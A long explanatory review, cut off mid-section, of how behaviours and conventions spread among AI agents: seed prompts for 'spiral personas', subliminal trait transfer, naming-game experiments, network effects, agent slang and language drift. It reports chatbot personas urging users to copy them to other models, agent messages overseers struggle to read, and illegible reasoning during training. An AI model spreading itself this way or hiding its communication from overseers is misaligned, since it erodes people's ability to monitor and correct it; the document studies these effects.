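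### Personas that people copied

Some patterns spread because people copied them between chats. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes "spiral personas", characters that ChatGPT took on in long conversations and that claimed to be conscious. Users and their chatbots then wrote "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out the same character in another chat. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* dates the wave to early April 2025, when many users of ChatGPT's 4o model reported that their AI had "awakened" and began to republish seeds they had found online. Lopez traces nearly all the personas to a version of ChatGPT, probably 4o, but reports that users commonly moved them to other models, apparently often at the chatbot's suggestion.

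These observational accounts draw on what users chose to post, so they include seeds that worked and few that did nothing. They therefore can't show how often a seed produces the persona. They also can't show whether the seed was necessary, because users who believe in the persona also ask leading questions, which could produce it without the seed. A better test would be to paste published seeds and ordinary texts of the same length into fresh chats on several models, and ask the same neutral questions in every chat. Raters would then look for the persona without knowing which text each chat had received.

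The comparison with parasites is also open to dispute. *Persona Parasitology* examines what it would predict if taken seriously. A reader's comment on Lopez's post suggests that people spread the text out of misguided altruism, to help what they take to be fellow sentient beings. Either way, to survive, a seed must bring out the persona in a model, and the result must persuade a person to copy it. The friction in this channel is the effort of pasting the text, and people's beliefs about the text determine whether they make that effort.

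### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A fixed model picks up a pattern only by reading it, but models also train on the output of other models. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from training data that does not mention it, an effect they call subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

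1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats, and then a request to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Software discards every answer that contains anything besides correctly formatted numbers.
3. A student model trains on the remaining numbers without ever seeing the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

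Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, when teacher and student were built on the same base model. It largely failed to cross between models that had started training from different random weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises their explanation, which rests on the shared starting point. In a simplified version, the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ. The outputs then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the outputs respond to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's change is

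Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

So the first training step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about. If the teacher's change included a preference for cats, training on its numbers may give the student some of that preference. The argument does not hold for models with unrelated weights, because the difference between them is large and the same weight has a different function in each. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the teacher that preferred cats was only given an instruction in its prompt.

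*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* challenges the idea that teacher and student must be related. It found that transfer did not require the two models to share starting weights, training data, data order, size or architecture. Transfer between different models could be stronger in one direction than in the other. In one of the paper's two settings, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These carry far more information than a written message, so transfer in that setting is weaker evidence about agents that exchange only text. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences for animals and faces can pass through an unrelated task with pictures and numbers, but it still describes the effect as particularly strong when the base model is the same.

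Whether a trait passes from teacher to student depends on the training method as well as on how related the two models are. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions the change can take. When the teacher had a preference for wolves, the share of student answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 9.1% at rank 4 and 10.3% at rank 512. Training all the weights removed the effect.

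The surrounding text mattered as much. Those students had trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction in the prompt, and when the researchers tested them without it, the share of answers that mentioned wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. When training and testing both used an instruction that named ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9% at rank 8, but the same students mentioned wolves in only 0.9% of answers under Qwen's own instruction. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way for traits to spread. They could not examine the OpenAI models in the same way because OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning details.

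A student that fails to acquire the teacher's trait may still have changed in other ways, which a test for that trait alone would miss. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer among 30 colours and found that colours formed clusters. A teacher's preference for one colour could raise the student's probability of naming a related colour more than its probability of naming the preferred colour.

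### Does a mixed group filter out one model's quirks?

If a pattern survives because all the agents share a bias, mixing in agents with different biases might remove it. Suppose the agents in the chain of Bayesian learners alternate between two models, one with a prior of 0.7 for A and the other with a prior of 0.3. At 10% noise, the first model's agents end up holding A 55% of the time and the second's 45%, so the opposite biases cancel when averaged over the chain. If both models have a prior of 0.7, alternating them gives the same result as using only one, however much they differ in other respects.

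When the agents' biases cancel out, neighbours agree less often. Two neighbours hold the same hypothesis 83% of the time in the chain with identical agents and 79% of the time in the mixed chain. With 40% noise, the figures are 59% and 44%, because each agent mostly falls back on its own prior and the chain keeps switching between A and B. The average is still balanced, but no stable pattern replaces the two biases. A mixed group therefore needs a less noisy channel than a uniform group to reach the same level of agreement.

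Perez and colleagues ran a version of this test with language models, comparing chains of only Mistral-7B or only Llama-3-8B with mixed chains started by either model. The attractor of a mixed chain often lay between those of the two uniform chains, as expected if each model pulled the text part of the way towards its own preferred value. The exceptions may arise because one model turns a text into something that the other would never have written and therefore treats differently. The experiment covers only one pair of small models and measures features of style, so it doesn't show whether a mixed team makes fewer mistakes.

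The uniform chains also indicate which patterns mixing models could remove. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o-mini made them longer, so a group that combined them would probably keep length steadier. All six models reduced toxicity almost to zero, so mixing them would not preserve an angry complaint. Developers train their models with similar aims, but that may not fully explain the shared drop in toxicity, because versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B without the final training to follow instructions had attractors for toxicity in much the same place.

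How far a pattern spreads by copying depends partly on the share of agents susceptible to it. Suppose each post has 20 readers and a phrase appeals only to agents built on one model, which repost it 20% of the time. If all the readers run on that model, each post leads on average to 4 new copies. If a quarter of them do, it leads to 1, and below that share the phrase dies out. This assumes that agents read posts from the whole population. If agents built on the same model mostly read each other, the phrase can persist among them. Requiring raters that differ from each other to approve a post applies the same idea to one message at a time. Neither a mix of models nor such a rule would stop a phrase that appeals to every model, and if Lopez is right that spiral personas moved from ChatGPT to other models, some of their seeds may be such phrases.

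The same filter also removes useful patterns. A team of identical agents might develop a shorthand that saves tokens, but an agent built on another model might misread it. In an extreme case, the robots in Chauhan and Bera's experiment mostly failed with partners from another training run, even though both were the same kind of network. Language models can fall back on ordinary language, so a mixed team would probably lose the shorthand and its savings but still be able to do the job.

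### Mixed populations that learn a code

Differences between agents can also help when they develop a code from scratch. Rita, Strub and colleagues investigated why larger populations of neural networks had not reliably produced more systematic languages, even though larger human communities tend to have them. In their game, a speaker describes an object with four attributes, each with four possible values, and a listener has to reproduce all four attributes. Messages can have up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20. At every step, the software picks one speaker and one listener at random from the population.

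When all networks learned at the same speed, larger populations developed codes about as systematic as those of small populations and coped slightly worse with new objects. In a second setup, each network had its own probability of learning from a round, so some learned much faster than others. Going from two speakers and two listeners to 20 of each then raised topographic similarity, which measures how far similar objects have similar messages, by 22% on average. Speakers' codes also became more alike, and the spread in topographic similarity between runs fell by half. Success on new objects stayed about the same.

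The gain seems to come from pairing speakers that learn fast with listeners that learn slowly. In the smallest populations, this pairing produced the most systematic codes and the reverse pairing produced the least systematic. A fast listener can learn almost any code, so the speaker has no reason to make its code regular. With a slow listener, the speaker succeeds only if its code can be learned from few lessons, much as in iterated learning, where the learner sees few examples. Rita and colleagues suggest that a large mixed population is more likely to contain some very slow listeners.

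The experiment varied how fast agents learn but not their biases, so it does not directly support the idea that diversity removes one model's quirks. It also suggests that researchers can get a systematic code with fewer agents by setting learning speeds directly. The best group of two speakers and two listeners with speeds set this way scored higher than even the largest mixed populations.

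## How does who talks to whom decide which conventions win?

A convention is a shared behaviour that works because others follow it too, such as a team's name for a folder. Several names would work equally well, so which one wins depends on which names agents see early and often, and therefore on which agents they talk to. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which pairs of agents earn points by choosing the same name.

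### The naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play the game. A typical group had 24 agents built on one model, with ten letters as the possible names. Each game goes like this:

1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, the letters in random order and a record of its last five games, which lists its own choices, its partners' choices and the points it earned.
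3. Each agent picks a letter.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.
5. The software adds the game to both records and drops the oldest entry.

Nothing rewards agreement across the group, and the prompt doesn't mention that there is a group. But if an agent expects its partner to pick a letter with probability b, choosing that letter earns it on average

100b − 50(1 − b) = 150b − 50,

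so the best choice is the letter it thinks its partner is most likely to pick. A letter that gets slightly ahead therefore gains more users. The agents in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* behaved much like this. Their partners' recent choices predicted what they would pick better than their own past scores did.

With every model Ashery and colleagues tested, the agents settled on a single convention, and with all but Llama 2, the least advanced, they did so within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, in about as many rounds as smaller groups.

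Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of the naming game, so critics argued that the results could reflect that data. They also called it trivial that an agent reuses a name that has worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the rules are standard and that the aim was to learn how whole populations behave under them. Knowing the game could help agents agree, but it would not explain why some letters won far more often than equivalent ones.

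### A bias that appears in the third game

Some of these preferences are easy to detect in a single agent. Agents given the whole alphabet nearly always start with A, and the group settles on A. Other preferences appear only after agents have played. In one test, Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. They picked M 48.7% of the time in the second game and 56.3% in the third.

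The way the model reacts to failure favours M. An agent that failed first with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but an agent that failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This gives M a small lead, so later agents meet it more often, and the group usually settles on it. Testing one agent with an empty memory would not reveal this bias, but testing with every possible memory would.

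### How many holdouts overturn a convention

Once a group has agreed on a convention, it normally keeps it. Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly by adding committed agents that always use the alternative. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that makes everyone else switch. It ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67% with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker convention without any committed agents. Experiments with people have found a critical mass of about 25%.

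A small bias can produce a range this wide. Suppose an ordinary agent uses the alternative if at least k of its last five partners did. If p is the share of committed agents, the share x of all agents using the alternative settles where

x = p + (1 − p) × P(at least k of 5 partners use it),

and each partner uses it with probability x. When p is small, the equation has a solution at a low x, so the alternative stays a minority habit. Above a certain p that solution disappears and everyone switches.

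| Partners needed to change an agent's choice | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 16.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 39.7% |

An agent that switches from Q to M after only two examples of M needs four examples of Q to switch from M to Q. This bias makes it about fourteen times as hard for Q to replace M as for M to replace Q. Ashery and colleagues also found that it took more committed agents to overturn the convention that groups preferred.

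The differences between models are less certain because the Llama 3 agents remembered three games instead of five. Under the simple rule above, that change alone lowers the critical mass for an agent that follows the majority from 16.5% to 11.1%.

### Agreement without a reward

Agents can also agree without being rewarded for matching. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), each agent starts with one of two meaningless options. The software repeatedly picks an agent, shows it every other agent's current option and prompts it to choose again. The agents have no memory and aren't instructed to agree.

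Let m be the lead of the first option, from −1 if everyone holds the second to 1 if everyone holds the first. For all but one of the ten models, the probability that an agent picks the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1].

The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random. At β = 2, in a group split 60 to 40, it joins the majority 69% of the time.

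Larger groups need a stronger majority force, β, to agree completely. Even in a unanimous group, each agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number is below one only if β exceeds (ln N)/2, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. But for most models, β falls as the group grows. The largest group that could still agree had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still high enough at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

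These limits don't apply to the naming game, where 200 agents agreed about as fast as 24. Agents there earn points for matching and see only their last few partners, however large the group is. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, agents in a larger group have to read a longer list of opinions. Miscounting probably doesn't explain the weaker majority force, because the models handled simple counting tasks about equally well at different lengths.

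AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* reasonably warns that well-coordinated agents can agree on a wrong decision, but the experiment had no wrong option. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the experiment did not test whether agents can resist a mistaken majority.

### What changes when agents have only a few partners

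In all these experiments, any agent could meet or observe any other. Networks with fewer links matter most in large populations, which are too expensive to simulate with live models. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) replaces each live model with a table of probabilities. With two words to choose from and a memory of five games, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers described each memory to the model and recorded the probability that it would choose each word. Simulations using these tables closely matched those with live models. The study found no single group size at which behaviour changes, because that size depends on the model and the choice, according to City St George's, one of the universities involved.

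Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put these tables into populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The tables came from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, and covered eleven pairs of words from a benchmark of social stereotypes, such as "she" and "he". The researchers compared four networks:

- **Well-mixed:** any agent can play any other.
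- **Unequal:** every agent has at least four partners, but a few hubs have up to 100. The average is 8.6 in a population of 10,000.
- **Nearly equal:** every agent has at least four partners and few have many more. The average is 4.8.
- **Regular:** every agent has exactly four partners.

In the last three, agents keep the same partners throughout. For every model except Llama, agreement was fastest in the well-mixed population and became slower in the order listed. QwQ agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long on the regular network as in the well-mixed population, depending on the words. With 16 partners each, they took at most 1.8 times as long, so agents don't need to meet everyone to agree quickly. Llama had no consistent order. The network made no clear difference for three of its word pairs, and the order was reversed for three others.

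The network rarely changed which word won. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 had the same usual winner on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In well-mixed populations, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with more. On the regular network, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. "Short" similarly replaced "tall". Both reversals became stronger in larger populations, so they weren't chance effects of small populations. This may be because keeping the same partners changes which memories agents have, and a model's preference depends on its memory, as it did with Q and M.

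### Why fixed partners can rescue agreement

Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old", or between "more" and "less", never reached agreement in well-mixed populations of 1,000 or more. On the regular and nearly equal networks, they reached agreement in every run with "young" and "old". With "more" and "less", they did so only in 10% of runs with 1,000 agents on the regular network. Smaller groups could agree on a word from either pair, but with 200 agents, choosing between "more" and "less" took an average of about 189,000 rounds in a well-mixed population and 87 on the regular network.

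The network could have restored agreement by giving agents few partners or by giving them the same partners each time. To separate these explanations, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled every link before each game but kept each agent's number of links. With the links reshuffled, no run with either pair reached agreement. An agent whose four partners change before every game is effectively in a well-mixed population, so restoring agreement depends on meeting the same partners repeatedly.

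Usually, though, fixed partners slow agreement down. When the researchers reshuffled the links for the 42 combinations that always agreed, 31 agreed faster and three agreed more slowly. The ten slowest combinations took 45% less time to agree. Neighbours that keep meeting can settle on a different word from the rest of the population, and these local agreements take time to overcome. For "young" and "old", however, a convention seems to need local agreement to get started at all.

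### Where committed agents have the most influence

Passaro and colleagues also measured the critical mass with the committed agents in different positions. The table gives the medians for populations of 10,000, across all models, word pairs and directions of change.

| Network | At the hubs | At random | At the least connected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Nearly equal | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |

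In every condition, changing the convention took the fewest committed agents, or tied for the fewest, when they were placed at hubs. The results vary more widely than the medians suggest, since the mean for hubs on the unequal network is 9.0%. In seven conditions with the committed agents in the least connected positions, the convention changed only when the entire population was committed.

The advantage of hubs seems to come almost entirely from how often they play. In the researchers' main procedure, the software picks a link at random and the agents at both ends play, so an agent with ten times as many links plays ten times as often. On the unequal network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have an average of 54.8 links, compared with 8.6 overall. They therefore fill

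2.5% × 54.8 / 8.6 ≈ 16%

of the places in all games. A random 16% of agents also fill 16% of the places, and so do roughly the least connected 35%, which have four or five links each. The critical share of conversations is about the same wherever the committed agents are, but at the hubs far fewer agents are enough to reach it. If so, limiting how often any one agent can play should remove most of the advantage.

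Fixed partners can also make a population's convention easier to overturn when the committed agents are placed at random. With Phi-4, the critical mass for replacing the preferred word fell from 28.8% in the well-mixed population to 12.8% on the regular network. Chance clusters of committed agents probably help. If 12.8% of agents are committed and everyone has four partners, about 8% of agents have at least two committed partners. Those agents hear the alternative in at least half their games and can pass it on after they switch. In a well-mixed population, every agent hears it from committed agents in only about 13% of its games.

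This pattern held in five of the eight combinations of model and direction. Llama was again an exception, since replacing its preferred word took 23.7% committed agents in the well-mixed population and 30.7% on the regular network. Fewer than 1% could usually overturn its less preferred words on any network, and for two pairs the group abandoned the less preferred word without any committed agents. A well-mixed test can therefore overestimate or underestimate how secure a convention is, depending on the model.

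### Clusters and long memories

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* varies how links are arranged among 16 agents, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, while keeping the number of partners per agent at three. It compares eight networks. In four of them, the links spread widely across the group. The other four, which the researchers call centralised, have more clustering or longer paths between agents. The agents remember two, five or ten games, and each combination of network and memory is run 18 times.

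The table gives the number of games before a group settled, meaning that the number of conventions in use stayed close to its final level.

| Network | Memory of 2 games | Memory of 10 games |
|---|---|---|
| Widely spread links | 419 | 615 |
| Centralised | 926 | 190 |

Agents with longer memories took longer to settle on a convention when links were widely spread, probably because they remembered choices that their partners had since abandoned. In centralised networks, agents with longer memories settled faster, because those that kept meeting the same neighbours could quickly commit to a local convention. But these groups often settled on several conventions instead of one. With a memory of ten games, pairs in centralised networks matched 89% of the time even though the groups hadn't fully agreed, so a high match rate between pairs doesn't mean the whole group shares one convention.

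In all eight networks, agents that connected separate parts of the network matched their partners less often than other agents did, and the gap was larger with longer memories. These connecting agents hear a different convention from each side.

The regular network in Passaro and colleagues' experiment also gave agents few partners, yet its populations nearly always agreed on one word. Its links were random, so it had few separate clusters. This suggests that clusters divide a group more than having few links does. However, one experiment also used two words and the other ten, and more words allow more local conventions.

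### Agents that know how many contacts they have

Passaro and colleagues assume that an agent with a given memory behaves the same way wherever it is in the network. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested a similar assumption in a different task. Each agent saw a political post and how many of its contacts had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. All the agents ran on Mistral 7B.

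Agents with many contacts needed a smaller fraction of them to share a post before sharing it themselves. When 2 out of 10 contacts had shared a post, agents shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 out of 100 had, agents shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

An agent reconsiders whenever another contact shares, so small probabilities add up. If f(i, k) is the probability that an agent with k contacts shares when i of them have done so, the probability that it has shared by the time m have is

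1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

With a 20% chance at each of three exposures, for example, the total is 49%.

Baumann and Starnini measured the response f for every number of contacts in their networks, which took about two million queries per post. These measurements predicted how far posts spread among 1,000 live agents, including roughly how many initial sharers a post needed to reach most of the group. When they used an average response regardless of the number of contacts, the predictions were often badly wrong. In networks with hubs, the average response predicted that a post would spread widely from almost no initial sharers, while the measured responses predicted that between 4% and 13% of agents had to share it first.

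This doesn't necessarily undermine the naming-game results. A naming-game agent chooses based only on its last five games and isn't told how many partners it has, so it can't react to that number. It would be a problem for applying the results to agents that can see their contacts, as on a social platform. The experiment also used only one small model, one prompt and four posts.

### When one option really is better

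When agents only have to agree on a name, any name will do, so the only disadvantage of a sparse network is delay. When one option is better, delay can be useful. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a model that the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied to scientific communities in 2007. Option A pays off half the time and option B slightly more often, but the agents don't know that B is better. They start with different beliefs, use whichever option they think is better and learn from their own results and their neighbours'. The group tends to reach agreement, but it can settle on A.

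In a simple example, four agents know that option A pays off 50% of the time. Each thinks there is a 60% chance that option B pays off 55% of the time and a 40% chance that it pays off 45% of the time. The truth is 55%. Each agent tries B ten times. About one agent in ten gets three or fewer successes by bad luck, and its belief that B is better falls to 40% or lower. It then switches to A and stops learning about B from its own results.

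If the agents work alone, all four give up on B after the first round in only about one in 9,000 cases. If they share every result, they all judge from the same 40 trials. 13% of the time, those trials contain 18 successes or fewer, so all four give up and nobody is left to discover the mistake. In a sparse network, an unlucky result reaches fewer agents, and those that keep testing B can later persuade the others to try it again. The group takes longer but is more likely to settle on B. This is called the Zollman effect.

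In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied that the effect holds only in a limited range of the model's settings, where the better option is hard to identify. In the example, if each agent tries B 100 times instead of ten, the chance that the connected group gives up after the first round falls from 13% to about 1.5%. A sparse network then has little error to prevent, but it still slows learning.

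Related work suggests that the best network depends on how agents learn. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) recounts that David Lazer and Allan Friedman found that less connected groups did better in simulations of complex problems. Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic later showed that this advantage depends on how agents learn from one another. Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and Lazer found that occasional communication can work better than constant communication because it gives agents time to explore independently. A dense network in which agents communicate only some of the time might therefore keep them exploring while still spreading good results quickly.

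There is little evidence yet on whether language models show the Zollman effect. *Collaborative Spatial Learning* notes that earlier studies of groups of language models had not varied the network on tasks of this kind. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) includes a game that looks similar. In each round, an agent either takes a safe reward of 10 or pays 8 to try an unknown option worth 24, for a net reward of 16. The unknown option has the same value every time and for every agent, so one attempt reveals it to everyone who sees the result. The Zollman effect arises when unlucky results mislead agents, which can't happen in this game, though agents may be tempted to let others take the risk.

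A direct test would need payoffs that vary by chance and agents with different starting beliefs, and it would have to run the same agents on both sparse and dense networks. In Zollman's model, starting beliefs differ at random, so some agents keep testing B after others have given up. Copies of one language model may all start with the same belief and give up after similar results, even if they never communicate.

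## What happens when people cannot read the channel?

Agents' messages can become hard for people to read in several ways. Agents that talk for weeks develop shorthand that outsiders haven't learned. Agents trained for a reward can drift away from ordinary language if the reward doesn't depend on using it. Some models exchange internal numbers instead of text. A glossary may make shorthand readable, and changes in training can limit drift, but neither helps with internal numbers.

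### Slang in simulated towns

In September 2026 Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, reported that agents living together in simulated towns had invented terms and passed them on. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) explains that the lab built these towns because most tests of agents last minutes or hours, but agents at work may run for weeks or months, long enough for their behaviour to drift.

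The findings about language come from the second run. *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that this run had eighty agents in eight towns and used close to fifty billion tokens. Seven towns each ran on one model: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Medium 3.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash or Qwen 3.7 Max. The eighth used a mix of models. Most of the towns ran for 16 days. The agents could vote, browse the web and run code, and they had a central bank, a market for attention and a reputation system.

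Nobody asked them to invent a language. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, told the *Guardian* that individual agents coined the terms and others adopted them. Some examples:

| Term | Town | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| name-first | Claude | putting one's own name to a claim and so taking responsibility for it |
| clean null | OpenAI | a confirmed absence of a signal, which counts as evidence |
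| cold read | Mixed | a check by someone with no stake in the outcome |
| forge-smith | DeepSeek | an agent that builds tools for others |
| the ledger remembers | Mistral | past conduct is on record and will affect later judgements |

Agents in the mixed town used "cold read" 1,472 times. The Mistral phrase appeared slightly under or slightly over 5,000 times, depending on the account.

Four of the five terms concern records, responsibility or evidence. As SmarterArticles points out, agents with a reputation to lose have more reason to develop words for trust. The economy the researchers built may therefore have shaped the vocabulary as much as the models or the channel did. Running the same models without a reputation system would help separate these influences.

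### How much could people follow?

The Russian outlet The Insider read the lab's full report, and its article *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения* gives the share of opaque messages as 40% in the Gemini town, 35% in the OpenAI town and 30% in the Claude town. The raters were language models, which were instructed to judge whether a technically trained observer could recover the general sense of a message.

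SmarterArticles gives higher figures for the same three towns in the first days of the run (roughly 55%, 50% and over 40%) and attributes them to human reviewers. The Insider is probably right about the method, because it describes the raters' instructions and warns that the figures are not the share of messages people failed to decipher.

It is also unclear whether the conversations became easier or harder to follow over time. *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, describes conversations that became harder to follow the longer the agents talked. But if the higher figures describe the first days and the lower ones the whole run, the conversations became easier to follow.

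The percentages also lack a baseline. A single message from a group of surgeons or programmers is often hard for an outsider to understand, and nobody has reported how the same raters would score such messages. Each model had only one town of its own, so the gap between 40% and 30% could be chance. Outsiders can't check the analysis yet because Emergence has announced the full transcripts but hasn't released them.

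### Unreadable or only unfamiliar?

One Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The "cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the paper had passed three reviews and improved with each. SmarterArticles argues that such sentences are compressed English rather than a cipher, because a reader who learns the terms can work out the rest.

A small experiment by Thorne (2026), in *Language and Innovation*, gives this some support. Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, asked ChatGPT to translate five of the agents' sentences. In one, it recovered the three reviews and the improvement but missed that the reviewers were independent. In another, it took "demurrage" to mean a charge for delay, the word's usual sense in shipping, but the word here meant a tax on idle wealth, according to Tech Times UK's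 *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026). For a sentence that called "Article 5" a scalpel, ChatGPT replied that nobody could tell what Article 5 was without context.

These are the mistakes a newcomer to a workplace would make. The translations were fluent even where they were wrong, so they could mislead a supervisor who relied on them. ChatGPT had just commented on the lab's findings, so it may have done better than a reader with no background.

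A better test would show people the same messages with and without a glossary. If the glossary made the messages understandable, they were jargon. If it didn't, they might have no clear meaning even to the agents. Researchers could check this by asking several agents from the same town to paraphrase the messages separately and seeing whether the paraphrases agree.

Niall Curry, a linguist cited by ČT24, suggests that agents may develop shorthand to communicate more efficiently and save computing power. Some terms fit this explanation, such as "clean null", which replaces a long phrase. But "cold read" has as many words as "independent review", and the sentence about the paper takes 13 words where "three independent reviews made the paper more accurate" takes eight. If the models' weights stayed fixed during the run, as is usual for commercial models, no training during the run rewarded brevity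 either. Part of the change may be a drift in style, like the one Perez and colleagues measured when models repeatedly rewrote one another's text. Comparing the length of each day's messages with that of plain paraphrases would show whether the agents saved any words.

### Codes that drift under a reward

Training can make agents depart from ordinary language more directly. In 2017, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Fortune (2026) recounts that the bots had no incentive to keep to English and developed a shorthand. One would send "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it wanted three items and the other could have the rest.

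Facebook's researchers changed the training of their bots so that the bots would keep to humanlike English. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) also describes the change as an adjustment to the model. Newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down because they had invented a language.

This kind of change, called language drift, can happen even when the shorthand has no advantage. If "i i i" and "I want three" earn the same reward, the reward does nothing to keep the agents using English, and small random changes during training can move them away from it. When both agents are learning, each can also adapt to the other's mistakes, so a garbled message that happens to work becomes part of the code.

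A common remedy is to penalise messages that a model of human language would be unlikely to produce:

objective = reward − β × log(π(m) / π₀(m))

Here π(m) is the probability that the agent sends message m, and π₀(m) is the probability that a fixed reference model, trained on human text, would send it. The average of log(π(m)/π₀(m)) over the agent's messages is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent has moved from the reference model. β sets the strength of the penalty.

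The best strategy under this objective sends each message with a probability proportional to π₀(m) × e^(reward/β). Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to write the English sentence as the shorthand. If the two earn the same reward, the agent will also prefer English by 1,000 to 1, however small β is, provided that training finds the best strategy. If the shorthand earns one point more, the result depends on β:

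| β | Shorthand messages for each English one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 |
| 0.145 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 22 |

A weak penalty therefore prevents accidental drift but not drift that the reward favours. Deducting reward for each symbol, which makes messages shorter, works against the penalty for the same reason.

The penalty can also leave messages fluent while their meanings change. A reference model that scores only how good the English is may assign "I'll take the hat" and "I'll take the ball" the same probability. The agents could then swap the two without any penalty, and a person reading the transcript would misunderstand their deals. To prevent this, training must also tie words to their ordinary meanings. The agents can practise on human examples between games, such as labelled pictures, or play with a fixed partner that has learned from people. Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Baroni showed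 in 2017 that agents' symbols can be nudged towards meanings people understand.

Drift also appears in the reasoning of current models. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers used other Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from training. In a few reinforcement learning environments, the reasoning became illegible over long runs, with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. The model typically switched style shortly before it called a tool or answered a person. This suggests that a model can keep its replies to people readable while text written for other purposes drifts, but it isn't evidence about messages between agents, because this was one model writing for itself.

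People may still be able to translate a code that has drifted. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* translated agents' learned codes into English without examples of messages paired with their translations. Codes from tasks with more varied meanings were easier to translate. When the task was complex but its meanings varied little, the codes were harder to interpret, though translation still worked. A fluent translation can be wrong, as ChatGPT's reading of "demurrage" illustrates.

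Two agents that understand each other may use a different code in each direction. In *From Grunts to Grammar* (2025), agents understood their partners but failed when paired with copies of themselves. Each agent had apparently learned to send one code and understand another, so a person who decoded an agent's messages might still not know which messages it would understand.

### Sending internal states

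Language models can avoid words altogether by exchanging embeddings, hidden states or a KV cache. Embeddings are the simplest. Suppose a sender gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%. In text, it has to pick one. A method called CIPHER, which Liu describes, instead sends a weighted average:

0.6 × embedding of "left" + 0.4 × embedding of "right"

The receiver can then take the sender's doubt into account, although the sender could also have written "probably left".

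The software passes on a hidden state by copying one layer's output for a token and inserting it into the receiver's calculation, often at the first layer. The hidden state reflects what the sender has computed so far, but doesn't give the receiver access to the earlier text.

A KV cache does. For every token, each attention layer stores a key, which helps the model find the token later, and a value, which holds what the model retrieves from it. To produce the next token, the model calculates a query q and compares it with every stored key k:

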